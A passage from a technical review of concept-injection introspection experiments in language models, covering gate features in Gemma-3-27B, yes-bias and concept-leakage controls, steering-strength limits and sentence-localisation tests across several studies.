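The same injections left the ratio at or below its normal value at most layers when the model was asked unrelated questions with an obvious answer of "no", such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. The rise therefore depends on the question, although that alone doesn't show that the model has recognised anything.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the late drop, none of which they tested. Training on human feedback may have penalised claims of unusual abilities, such claims may be rare in the text the model first learned from, or the model may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. Results from other models support the first. Macar and colleagues found that OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training, could not tell injected trials from control trials until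 after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers.

### Evidence carriers and gates

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gives the most detailed account of how Gemma-3-27B gets from an injection to an answer. Macar and colleagues used transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate a model's feed-forward blocks but split their work into many features. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. For an injection at layer 37, the steps are as follows:

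1. The vector changes the residual stream, and features in the next few layers respond, most of them in layer 38. Hundreds of thousands of these features become more active as the injection gets stronger. Macar and colleagues call them *evidence carriers*. Some are specific to a concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and are normally active on interjections or informal turns of phrase.
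2. The evidence carriers reduce the activity of *gates*, which are features in layers 45 to 61 that push the model towards "No". The most important gate is in layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no".
3. If the gates become quiet enough, the default "No" loses its support and the model can claim an injection.

The gates are most active when there is no injection. Their activity falls whether the experimenter adds or subtracts a concept vector, so a graph of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. A single evidence carrier cannot produce that shape, because its activity increases in only one direction. Different carriers must respond to opposite directions and suppress the same gates.

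This could explain why Claude Opus 4.1 reported subtracted vectors about as often as added ones, though nobody has looked for gates in Claude. Macar and colleagues found a similar effect in Gemma. They took pairs of concepts the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. Both directions led to detection in 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts the model usually missed.

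The gates are the "No" features that Macar and colleagues reset to their uninjected values, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. They call this "ablation", a word that usually means removing a component. Here it switches the gates back on, because their values are high without an injection. In the opposite experiment, they copied the gates' low values from injected trials into trials without an injection, and the model claimed an injection up to 25.1% of the time. Most detections therefore require low gate values, but low gate values alone only sometimes make the model report an injection.

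The 200 features that most strongly promote "Yes" had almost no effect in either experiment. So in this model, detection seems to depend more on suppressing a default "no" than on promoting "yes".

Replacing the whole output of the layer-45 feed-forward block lowered detection less, from 39.0% to 24.2%, probably because many gates are in later layers. This block was the only component whose output significantly raised detection when copied from an injected run into an uninjected one.

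The evidence carriers have a more diffuse effect than the gates. In the six concepts that Macar and colleagues examined closely, resetting all the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate at strength 4. They had to reset about 441,000 carriers to lower detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, whereas resetting fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect.

The gates do not fully explain why the model detects some concepts and misses others. The main gate is less suppressed for concepts the model rarely detects, but its activity correlates only weakly with the detection rate (r = −0.23) and accounts for about 5% of the variation in detection rate between concepts.

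Zou and colleagues found a similar arrangement in three smaller models, but in attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. The models had to find which of ten tokens had been altered. In each model, 32 middle-layer heads affect whether it reports any position, and one or two later heads help select the position. When the researchers reset the middle-layer heads to the values they have without an injection, the model tended to deny the injection by answering "none", even if the later heads still carried usable information about its position.

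The two studies disagree about which components matter. In Gemma-3-27B, Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head mattered much and that disabling a whole layer's attention had little effect. The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. Zou and colleagues inject at one earlier token, so attention has to carry any signal to the token where the model answers. Macar and colleagues keep injecting throughout the answer, so the vector is already at that token.

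### From a smooth signal to a sudden answer

A small invented model shows how gates could turn a steadily growing signal into a sudden change of answer. Suppose that gate activity $g$ starts at 10 and falls by 2 for each unit of strength until it reaches zero. Suppose also that each unit of gate activity lowers the log-odds of "yes" by 1:

$$g = \max(0,\ 10 - 2\alpha), \qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p} = 2 - g$$

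| Strength | Gate activity | Probability of "yes" | Probability if the log-odds are 4 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 2 | 6 | 1.8% | 50% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 8 | 0 | 88% | 99.8% |

At strength 2, the gate has lost 40% of its activity, but an experimenter would expect only one "yes" in 50 trials. At strength 4, they would expect 25. A concept that reduces the gate's activity half as fast would need twice the strength to reach the same level.

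In the last column, something other than the injection, such as a change to the prompt, makes "yes" more likely on every trial. The model reaches 50% at strength 2 instead of 4, and false positives rise only to 1.8%. A general push towards "yes" can therefore lower the detection threshold without causing many false positives. If the push were twice as large, half of the control trials would be false positives.

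Detection can rise steeply with injection strength. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report injections. In one of them, Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero at strengths below 1 and above 90% by strength 2. Macar and colleagues found an S-shaped curve when they changed the vector's direction instead of its strength. They moved the vector in a straight line from the average for rarely detected concepts towards the average for often detected ones, and detection reached 50% slightly beyond the second average.

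A threshold can also arise without gates. Rivera and Africa treat detection as the problem of finding a signal in noise, where the noise is the normal variation in activations between prompts. If $\Sigma$ describes that variation, the signal-to-noise ratio for a vector $v$ is

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \alpha\sqrt{v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v}$$

The ratio is high if activations normally vary little along the vector's direction. Suppose it is 2 at strength 1, and the model reports an injection only when the signal is at least 3 standard deviations above its normal mean, which keeps false positives near 0.1%. The model would then detect about 2% of injections at strength 0.5, 16% at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.

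A denial at low strength could mean that the signal is lost in normal variation, or that the signal is clear but the gates still bias the answer towards "no". No prompt can recover a lost signal, but if the gates are responsible, weakening their effect should reveal detections that were already possible.

### How far the lower limit can move

Changing only the prompt can improve the readout for at least some injections. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a background document that explained how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the same vectors and strength, the average probability of "yes" rose from 0.3% to 39.9% on injected trials and from 0.2% to 0.8% on control trials. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect with this question.

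A general push towards "yes" cannot explain these numbers. On control trials, the odds of "yes" rose about fourfold. The same increase in odds would raise the "yes" rate on injected trials from 0.3% to about 1.2%, far below the observed 39.9%. The document must also have made the answer more sensitive to the injection. It made the injected concept easier to recover from a list of nine as well, raising the mutual information from 0.61 to 1.05 bits.

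The 39.9% is a probability averaged over trials, not the share of written reports that were correct. The effect also doesn't hold for every model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy on the yes-or-no question from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Changing the model slightly can also lower the limit. Macar and colleagues added a trained bias vector at layer 29 of Gemma-3-27B, which raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and forced identification by 21.9 points. They trained the vector on 400 concepts to make the model name the concept when there was an injection and deny one when there was not. The vector improved detection from a wide range of layers, but forced identification only from a narrower band. This fits the evidence that the two abilities depend on partly different components.

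The bias vector seems to work by bypassing the gates. A logit lens shows that it contains a general push towards "YES", most visible in layers 33 to 36. With the vector in place, the main gate is suppressed, and features in layers 58 to 61 contribute more to the answer.

Macar and colleagues conclude that the bias vector mainly makes the model's reports more assertive, and their other tests support this. In one, they inserted a passage into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether the model had written it. With the bias vector, the model recognised the insertion 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3% without it. The vector lowers the threshold for reporting an injected thought but does not improve self-knowledge in general.

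Weakening Gemma's refusal behaviour also raised detection.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts many of the model's weights, produces some of the highest detection rates. Rivera and Africa trained their models on 500 concepts at strengths from 0.5 to 16, injecting about two-thirds of the way through each model at the last token of the prompt. The models also had to learn to reject trials with no injection and trials with random vectors. On 121 new concepts, detection in Qwen 2.5 32B rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and the model named the concept on 71.2% of trials. No model gave false positives in this test. The gains varied widely, and Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

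The fine-tuned models may be using a signal that the original models already had. In Gemma 2 9B, Rivera and Africa tracked the change an injection causes from layer to layer. These changes initially differ between concepts, but by the last layer they have all turned towards a shared direction. A simple linear rule predicts this movement almost as well in the original model as in the fine-tuned one. In the original model, the signal does not trigger a report, so fine-tuning may have redirected an existing process towards the answer.

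This training can damage other abilities. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the learned changes at 90% strength kept detection at 100% but raised the maths score only to 33.2%. Training also failed to make an early layer usable. When Rivera and Africa trained and tested Gemma with injections a quarter of the way through the model, it reported an injection on every control trial.

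### Does the signal disappear at high strengths?

Nothing in Gemma's detection circuit suggests that a strong injection should be harder to notice. The evidence carriers become more active as strength increases, and the gates' activity stays low at both extremes. Forced identification also improves with strength. Coherent reports therefore probably become rarer at high strengths because the model fails to write the answer, not because it loses the internal signal. This is an inference from separate measurements, since the share of garbled answers doesn't show how active the gates were on those trials.

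One test would be to inject the vector at high strength only while the model reads the prompt, then remove it before the model answers. If the reports became coherent again and still claimed an injection, that would suggest strong injections fail mainly because they disrupt the writing of the answer. If the model went back to denying an injection, or its answers stayed garbled, the damage would have happened before it started writing.

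### How a large vector crowds out the question

The simplest explanation of incoherence follows from the way transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it. Suppose that an injection of relative strength $r$ is at right angles to the original activation. Writing $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ for the two directions at length 1, the rescaled activation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\hat h \;+\; \frac{r}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}\,\hat v$$

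The original activation keeps 98% of its usual size at a relative strength of 0.2, 71% at 1, 24% at 4, and 12% at 8. At the higher strengths, the information about the question is still present, but the next layer receives it at a small fraction of its normal size, alongside a much larger signal for "bread". Later layers cannot easily correct this because their outputs do not grow in proportion to the enlarged stream.

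Studies of steering often avoid very strong injections. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), for example, tests relative strengths from 0 to 1, so the added vector is never longer than the activation.

A large vector also takes over the choice of the next word. Suppose that a model is about to begin its answer and considers only three words. Without an injection, it gives "I" a score of 6, "warm" a score of 1 and "bread" a score of 0. Each unit of a "bread" vector adds 2 to the score for "bread" and, as a side effect, 1 to the score for "warm". Softmax then gives these probabilities:

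| Strength | "I" | "warm" | "bread" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 84% | 4% | 11% |
| 4 | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| 8 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

As the injection gets stronger, "warm" first becomes more likely and then fades as "bread" takes over, much like the rising and falling tokens in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*. The paper's simplified model also predicts that words outside the target concept start to fade while words for the concept are still becoming more likely. This keeps the text on topic when the goal is to make the model talk about bread, but it harms the model's report of the injection, which needs words outside the concept, such as "I", "detect" and "yes".

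If the vector is present at every token of the answer, as in Lindsey's design, it favors the same word each time the model chooses one, which could explain the repetition seen at high strengths. In a real model, the final rescaling stops the scores from growing without limit, but as the strength increases, they approach values that depend on the vector and hardly at all on the question.

### When steering breaks the output

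To find out when steering fails in practice, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered answers from three small models. They used 150 target concepts, including topics, writing styles and formats. A grader sorted the answers into those that lacked the concept, those that expressed it while answering the prompt, and those that failed to answer coherently. As strength increased, fewer answers lacked the concept but more were incoherent, so successes rose and then fell. In one example, a model that should have added emojis while explaining machine learning produced an unbroken row of them.

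The range of injection strengths that worked differed greatly between concepts. For some, a small increase in strength took the model from ignoring the concept to writing incoherently, while others had a wide working range.

Fan and colleagues then tried to predict each outcome from the first few tokens. They ran the same tokens through the model with and without steering and compared the activations, so differences in the text could not affect the comparison. A classifier trained on these comparisons recognised 87% to 93% of the incoherent answers. In the models steered with difference vectors, the kind most injection studies use, more than 75% of the classifier's predictive information came from the first two tokens. The activations already show that the answer is likely to fail before the text has had time to become repetitive.

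The direction in which steering moved the activations predicted the outcome better than the distance it moved them. This is a correlation, and the task was to express a concept, which is easier than reporting that someone injected it. Still, it suggests that the vector's size cannot be the whole explanation.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested this more directly in Qwen3-1.7B. They either subtracted three features together or applied random vectors. Both changes made the activation about 1.5 times its original length and rotated it by the same angle. Subtracting the three features could turn a soup recipe or tyre-changing instructions into grammatical sentences filled with placeholders. Using a strict test, they found this kind of damage in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for the random vectors. Feature directions also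 caused more damage than random vectors of matching size in two other models.

Two concept vectors of the same relative strength could therefore have different upper limits, depending on what else they disturb. Random vectors also do damage, reducing the variety of words in the answers by about a third at the matched strength.

The same study shows that some coherence checks can miss damage. Common automatic checks look for repeated loops or unusual lengths, and in some conditions they detected no failures even though word variety had fallen to a third of normal. A sweep that relied on them would place the upper limit too high. Most of the injection studies instead use a language model to judge whether an answer makes sense, which should catch more of these cases.

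Another proposed explanation is that steering puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves a version of this for random steering vectors, showing that with probability 1, no prompt produces exactly the steered activation. This result does not explain the upper limit, because it applies equally to tiny and huge injections. The limit would depend on how far the steered activation is from normal ones and in which direction, which the theorem doesn't measure.

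Training can also raise the upper limit. Rivera and Africa steered the original Qwen 2.5 32B, and versions trained to detect injections, towards wrong answers to factual questions. At strength 32, 55% of the original model's answers were incoherent, but the trained versions stayed fluent, so a vector of that size doesn't always cause incoherence. The trained versions' fluent answers were disproportionately the wrong ones that the vector promoted, which shows that the vector can still control a coherent answer at high strength.

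## Could the injection produce correct-looking answers without any self-knowledge?

Suppose an experimenter injects "bread", and the model answers that it detects an injected thought about bread. Two effects could together produce that answer without any self-knowledge. The injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which is called yes-bias. Once the model has answered "yes" and must name a concept, the vector may make "bread" the most likely word, which can be called concept leakage. The answer would pass Lindsey's grading rules, including the rule that the claim must come before the concept. Yes-bias completely explains the yes-or-no results in at least one small model. In larger models, it explains a lot at some layers and much less at others.

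### Causal bypassing

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe a general problem with testing whether a report depends on an internal state. A researcher changes the state and checks whether the report changes too, but the intervention may affect the report without going through the state. For example, suppose a model is trained to take risks and then describes itself as a risk-taker. It may be drawing on its new tendency, or it may have learned both the tendency and the description directly from the training data. The description is true either way, but it depends on the tendency only in the first case.

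Morris and Plunkett thought that naming an injected concept was highly vulnerable to this problem, because a vector for "all caps" by itself makes words about capital letters more likely. Claiming that an injection had occurred seemed safe to them, because capital letters have nothing to do with being injected, and they saw no way for the vector to cause that claim except through the altered state. They therefore called Lindsey's experiment the only one they knew of that ruled out bypassing.

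They later added a correction, because a commenter had suggested how the injection could produce correct-looking answers without self-knowledge. Suppose a playwright will win $1,000 for working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play, and the next scene has a neuroscientist stimulating a patient's brain and asking what the patient feels. The easiest solution is to have the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, even though the playwright hasn't noticed any aardvark in their own mind. An "ocean" vector might similarly push the model towards an answer in which "ocean" fits, and in Lindsey's conversation the word fits most naturally after a "yes".

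Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then deny an injection and still write about the injected concept. Claude Opus 4.1 reported injections on 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual rate. Macar and colleagues tried the same change on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, along with a prompt that rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept. With both prompts, the models still detected a moderate share of injections and had no false positives. A push to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain most of the "yes" answers, though a bias towards answering "yes" still could.

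### When "yes" rises for every question

Hahami and colleagues found the clearest case of yes-bias. In their yes-or-no task, they compared the scores Llama 3.1 8B gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next word. For injections at layer 0 and strength 5, apparent detection accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then made the same injections but asked factual questions whose answer is clearly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At layer 0 and strength 5, the injection moved the score difference towards "YES" by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual ones. The table gives the averages over all five strengths.

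| Injection layer | Shift on detection question | Shift on factual questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.65 | +1.66 | −0.01 |
| 4 | +0.49 | +0.50 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.13 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| 16 | −0.38 | −0.37 | −0.01 |
| 30 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.02 |

The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. Without the factual questions, the sweep would show a clear working range at layer 0, with accuracy above 94% at strengths 2 to 5, but no working range remains once those questions are included.

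The 97.3% is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is adjusted for the model's usual preference for "NO". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. The injection reduced that lead by 3.19, to 0.77, so on average the model still favoured denying the injection.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* concludes from this comparison that strength changes the size of the affirmative bias but not the model's sensitivity to the injection. It covers the same model, layers and strengths, so it should not count as independent confirmation. *Introspection or confusion?*, a 2025 post by Victor Godet, found a similar effect in Mistral 22B. When Godet varied layer and strength, the results for a control question followed the same pattern as those for the introspection question. The effect also appeared in Qwen and Llama models as small as 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

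Godet calls the effect "confusion", which suggests something slightly different from yes-bias. An injection might make the model less sure of any answer, which would look like yes-bias whenever the usual answer is "no". The replication on 14 open models tested this with questions whose usual answer is "yes", such as whether the Earth is round. Yes-bias should make "yes" more likely on these questions, whereas confusion should make it less likely. Individual models gave mixed results, but across questions the injection tended to shrink the gap between the two answers, whichever had been more likely.

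Confusion makes it harder to choose a fair control question. Suppose an injection halves every gap between "yes" and "no". A question that starts with "no" ahead by 8 moves 4 towards "yes", while one that starts with "no" ahead by 2 moves only 1. If the detection question starts at 8 and the control question at 2, subtracting the control's shift leaves +3, which looks like introspection. Swapping the starting points gives −3. Neither result reflects self-knowledge, so a control question should start with about the same preference for "no" as the detection question.

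Across the 14 models, injection moved the detection question only 0.013 further towards "yes" than the factual questions, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.14 to +0.16. But that average combines large effects in opposite directions, from +4.14 in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen to −2.83 in a 32-billion-parameter one. The scores also seem to pool seven depths and five strengths. If a model could detect injections at only two of those 35 settings, its pooled score might barely change.

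### Evidence against a general push towards "yes"

Lindsey's main test for yes-bias was to inject the same vectors while asking Claude Opus 4.1 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". The model did not say "yes" more often. This rules out an injection that makes the model agree with everything, but a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed because Lindsey counted written answers rather than measuring the probability of "yes". A shift in log-odds that raises claims of detection from 3% to 20% would raise the chance of "yes" on a factual question only from 0.01% to 0.08%.

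Lederman and Mahowald checked both the written answers and the probabilities in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked 20 simple questions while injecting the ten concepts that each model detected most often, with 750 injected trials per question. Qwen normally answered "no" to 18 of the questions. Under injection, it answered "yes" less than 3% of the time to 17 of those, but 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, perhaps for the same reason that it often guesses "apple". Llama normally answered "no" to 19, and its rate of "yes" answers under injection rose above 1% only for the question of whether snakes have eyelids, where it reached 11.2%. These rates pool all layers and strengths, so the two high rates may be much higher at some settings.

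The probabilities are stronger evidence than the answers. Injection in the middle layers raised the probability of "yes" relative to "no" for the detection question, but injection at most layers didn't do this for these simple questions. So a general shift like the one in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't explain the results in these two larger models.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested whether some concept vectors simply point in a direction that means "yes". Gemma-3-27B sometimes claims an injection for both a vector and its opposite, although reversing a "yes" vector should push the model towards "no". Macar and colleagues also found the direction that best separated the average often-detected vector from the average rarely detected one. When they replaced often-detected concepts' component along that direction with a rarely detected concept's, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When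 they kept that component and swapped the rest of the vector, it fell to 44.4%. Both parts matter about equally, so no single "yes" direction can account for the results.

Confusion could still produce correct-looking answers, because a disturbance in either direction might make the model less sure of "no". In Gemma, at least, it would have to be a kind of confusion that random vectors don't cause, because random vectors of the same relative strength never produced a claim of injection. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also found that their concept vectors never turned a correct "no" into a "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions.

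### Questions closer to the detection question

Unlike a question about penguins, Lindsey's prompt says that a researcher can do something unusual to the model and will do it on half of the trials. This framing might make a disturbed model more likely to agree, so Lederman and Mahowald wrote control questions that kept it.

In one set of control prompts, the researcher claims to be able to give the model the feeling of having hands, a sense of touch, visual images, or a view of the researcher's face. With a concept injected at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it had hands it could feel. Another control prompt says that Donald Trump will inject thoughts into a cow's mind on half of the trials. Qwen never agreed that this was happening when no concept was injected into Qwen itself, but it agreed in 16.3% of its coherent answers with an injection at the same layer and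 strength.

These rates are far higher than those for most of the simple questions, which suggests that much of this model's yes-bias depends on the framing. But neither the hands question nor the cow question produced as many "yes" answers as the real detection question at the same layers. Lederman and Mahowald take this as evidence that the model has some access to its own state. They note that the model more readily accepts a claim about injected thoughts, which a researcher can inject, than one about having hands.

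But the gap could also arise without any self-knowledge. A model disrupted by the injection might accept whichever unusual claim seems most plausible, and its training data may describe experiments that alter a model's activations. A better control would ask about an equally plausible change that the researcher has not made, such as switching off some of the model's attention heads. If the injection produced as many "yes" answers to that question as to the question about injection, the model would be reporting some kind of interference without identifying which kind.

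The third-person control comes closer to this. Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of Lindsey's conversation with another AI and asked whether someone had injected a thought into that other AI. They were actually injecting the vector into the model reading the transcript. That model had no evidence about the other AI, so it had no reason to say "yes". At many layers, though, it said "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself, and sometimes more often.

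At those layers, a claim of detection is weak evidence of self-knowledge, but the model may still have an internal signal. It might register that something is wrong and attribute the problem to whichever model the question is about. It would then still fail to report its own state correctly, but for a different reason than a bias towards "yes".

At layers 20 to 35 and strengths 5 and 6, Qwen made claims about itself clearly more often than claims about the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of "direct access", meaning that the model does not infer its own state the way it would infer another model's. They have since lost confidence in that interpretation because the third-person prompt was also much longer than the original.

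Lederman and Mahowald separated the effect of length from that of subject by writing long prompts in which the transcript shows the model itself. At early layers, these produced about as few claims of injection as the long prompt about another AI, so much of the original gap came from prompt length. They then tried a short third-person prompt that asks "you, Qwen" to detect thoughts injected into a separate model called "Chat". Claims about Chat were far more common than with the long prompt, but still often significantly less common than claims about Qwen itself. The remaining gap gives some support to direct access, although they are wary of it because the prompts are so delicate and the "Chat" role is unfamiliar to the model.

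Claude Opus 4.1 also said "yes" more often under injection when Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts. The rate rose from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. The other extra "yes" answers could reflect a vague signal or a bias that appears only when the question is about the model's own experience, and the answers to the factual questions don't show which.

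### Does the vector supply the name?

If concept leakage explains the answers, the model should produce the injected word whenever it has an opportunity, whether or not the question mentions injected thoughts. Lindsey accepts this explanation for answers to "What are you thinking about?", which may show only an impulse to talk about the concept.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured the effect of leakage alone. They injected the same vectors but asked each model for the main object in the image and the first word that came to mind. The table shows how often each model wrote the exact concept word under this steering-only prompt and under the usual prompt about injected thoughts.

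| Model | Asked about injected thoughts | Steering-only prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 31.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.3% | 8.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.7% | 2.0% |

In Gemma, asking about an injected thought makes the right word over nine times as common, which is hard to explain by leakage alone. In the other four models, asking makes the word less common, so leakage is enough to explain their few correct answers.

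The Gemma comparison has two weaknesses. First, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best results on the question about injected thoughts. The steering-only prompt might do better at another setting, so it would be fairer to compare each prompt at its own best setting. Second, a vector of the same strength could have more influence on the question about injected thoughts. A model asked for the first word that comes to mind may have a strong default answer that the vector has to overcome, while a field for the content of an injected thought has no obvious default.

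The 14-model replication ran another test of whether models know the injected concept. It asked each model whether it detected an injected thought about a named concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept's vector or one of the five vectors least like it. A model that knows what the thought is about should be more likely to say "yes" when the question names the injected concept. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

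This mismatch test is strong evidence that these models lack reliable access to the concept, but it does not show that they fail to detect the injection. A model that detects an injection without identifying the concept would respond equally to both vectors, as Lederman and Mahowald's account of detection without content predicts. The test also averages over a grid of layers and strengths, so it could miss an effect of matching that appears only in a small part of the grid.

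### An injected thought or an odd prompt?

A model could pass all of these controls by detecting that something is unusual, without knowing that anyone has changed its activations. In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials with an injection, so detecting unusualness and detecting an injection would produce the same answers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguishes between the two by adding trials in which the prompt makes the state unusual. In this "gaslight" condition, there is no injection, but the user's message tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept.

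When the only options were an injected thought or no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B behaved much like Claude. They made few false claims on ordinary control trials and detected a fair share of injections, but they frequently classified gaslight trials as injections. Singh and colleagues then added a third option, a manipulation through the text. Llama's accuracy was near chance, and it chose the injection option disproportionately often. Qwen tended to report that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options but failed with three.

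The three-way results are hard to interpret because the models strongly favored one option, which may mean they handled the format badly. The confusion between gaslight trials and injections is more informative, though it is somewhat reasonable. A prompt telling a model that it is obsessed with oceans may well make oceans prominent in its activations, and "injected thought" was the closest description available.

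Singh and colleagues also argue that accuracy alone cannot establish introspection in their strong sense, which requires that the model represent facts about its own representations. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector became too long. It would reliably detect many injections without monitoring anything as its own state.

Zou and colleagues do not see detecting an anomaly as an alternative to introspection. They argue that detecting a change inside the model meets Lindsey's definition of introspection if the report depends on the change, the causal path stays inside the model, and the report does more than put the change into words. Part of the dispute is therefore about what should count as introspection. In the gaslight trials, the models could not reliably tell where the oddness came from, and both sides can accept that this shows a limit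 on what the models know.

### Localisation: tasks where "yes" is not an answer

Godet later proposed a test that avoids yes-bias. The prompt lists five numbered sentences, the experimenter injects a vector over one of them, and the model has to complete a statement saying which sentence contains the injected thought. A general push towards "yes" would not help the model, and neither would a preference for one number, because the experimenter injects at each position in turn. In a sweep of Gemma-3-27B, the model chose correctly on 98% of 50 predictions when the injection was at layer 18, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

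Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose yes-or-no results they had just explained away, to identify the sentence. The model found the right one 88% of the time at layer 2 and strength 5, and 65% at layer 4 and strength 8. For injections beyond layer 8, accuracy fell to the 10% expected from guessing. They also injected two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths to cancel any preference for one position. The model was right up to 83% of the time at layer 3, but averaged 47% across layers 15 to 30, no better than guessing.

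Localisation can work over only a very small range of settings. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 100% on the ten-sentence task at its best setting before training, but averaged 16.8% over the whole grid.

Zou and colleagues added "none" to the list of possible answers, so their task tests detection and location together. Across six ways of labelling the ten positions, their three models found the altered token on 44% to 66% of injected trials. These rates are for concepts the researchers had selected because the models localised them well. Random vectors of the same length gave results below chance, so the size of the disturbance alone was not enough to produce these rates. The models also did not usually pick out the position when the researchers wrote the concept word there instead of injecting the vector.

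A model can still report a position when nothing was injected. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the digit labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" on only 13.3% of trials without an injection, compared with 70% when the digits were in order. An experimenter who wants to claim that the model can detect whether there was an injection therefore needs to report a false-positive rate alongside the localisation score.

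Another, simpler explanation of localisation is that the injection may make one sentence seem odd, and the model may choose the odd sentence. Follow-up tests on Qwen2.5-14B support this. The model chose the injected sentence 89.2% of the time when asked about an injected thought, 90.0% when asked which sentence was most abstract, and 80.4% when asked which stood out. It chose that sentence only 4.6% of the time when asked which it preferred, so the injection does not simply make the model answer every question with that sentence's number. Many of the vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", which may explain the high rate for "most abstract".

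In another test, one sentence contained typos and none had an injection. The same model always identified the sentence with typos as the one with the injected thought. When a different sentence did have an injection, the model still chose the one with typos 93.8% of the time and the injected one 6.1%. Warning the model that one sentence might be an unusual-looking decoy made almost no difference.

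Correct localisation is good evidence that a model can use information about an injection in its answer, and yes-bias can't produce it. It is weaker evidence that the model distinguishes a change to its activations from something strange in the text. It is also weak evidence about the settings that Lindsey and others use. Gemma localises injections well at layer 18, a depth of 0.29, but detects and names them best at layer 37, so success at localising an early injection can't rule out yes-bias at a later layer.

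### What subtracting a control does to a working range

Controls affect a sweep's conclusions most when the experimenter runs them at every setting. The invented numbers below show how often a model says "yes" to the detection question at five layers, before and after subtracting its "yes" rate on each of three possible control questions. The working range is every layer with a rate of at least 20%.

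| Layer | "Yes" to detection question | Control A, then difference | Control B, then difference | Control C, then difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 40%, 10 points | 48%, 2 points | 48%, 2 points |
| 30 | 55% | 20%, 35 points | 45%, 10 points | 50%, 5 points |
| 40 | 40% | 10%, 30 points | 15%, 25 points | 38%, 2 points |
| 50 | 30% | 15%, 15 points | 8%, 22 points | 29%, 1 point |
| 60 | 10% | 5%, 5 points | 5%, 5 points | 9%, 1 point |

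Before subtraction, the range covers layers 20 to 50 and peaks at layer 30. Subtracting control A narrows the range to layers 30 and 40. Subtracting control B shifts it to layers 40 and 50 and moves the peak to layer 40, because most of the "yes" answers at layer 30 were bias. Subtracting control C eliminates the range. An experimenter who ran control B only at layer 30, the original peak, would find a difference of just 10 points and might wrongly conclude that the model could not detect injections at any layer.

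Subtraction also makes the results noisier. With 50 trials per question, a difference between 55% and 45% has a margin of error of about 20 points. Many sweeps in this literature have enough trials to find a peak in the raw rate but not in the difference.

Control C resembles the factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B, which eliminate the apparent range entirely. Control A is closer to the long third-person prompt in Qwen3-235B, which left a clear advantage only at early layers. The short prompt about "Chat" produced many more "yes" answers, and subtracting those would leave a smaller advantage at the same layers. The measured size of the working range therefore depends on the wording of the control as well as on the model.

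## Does a setting that works carry over to new concepts, prompts and models?

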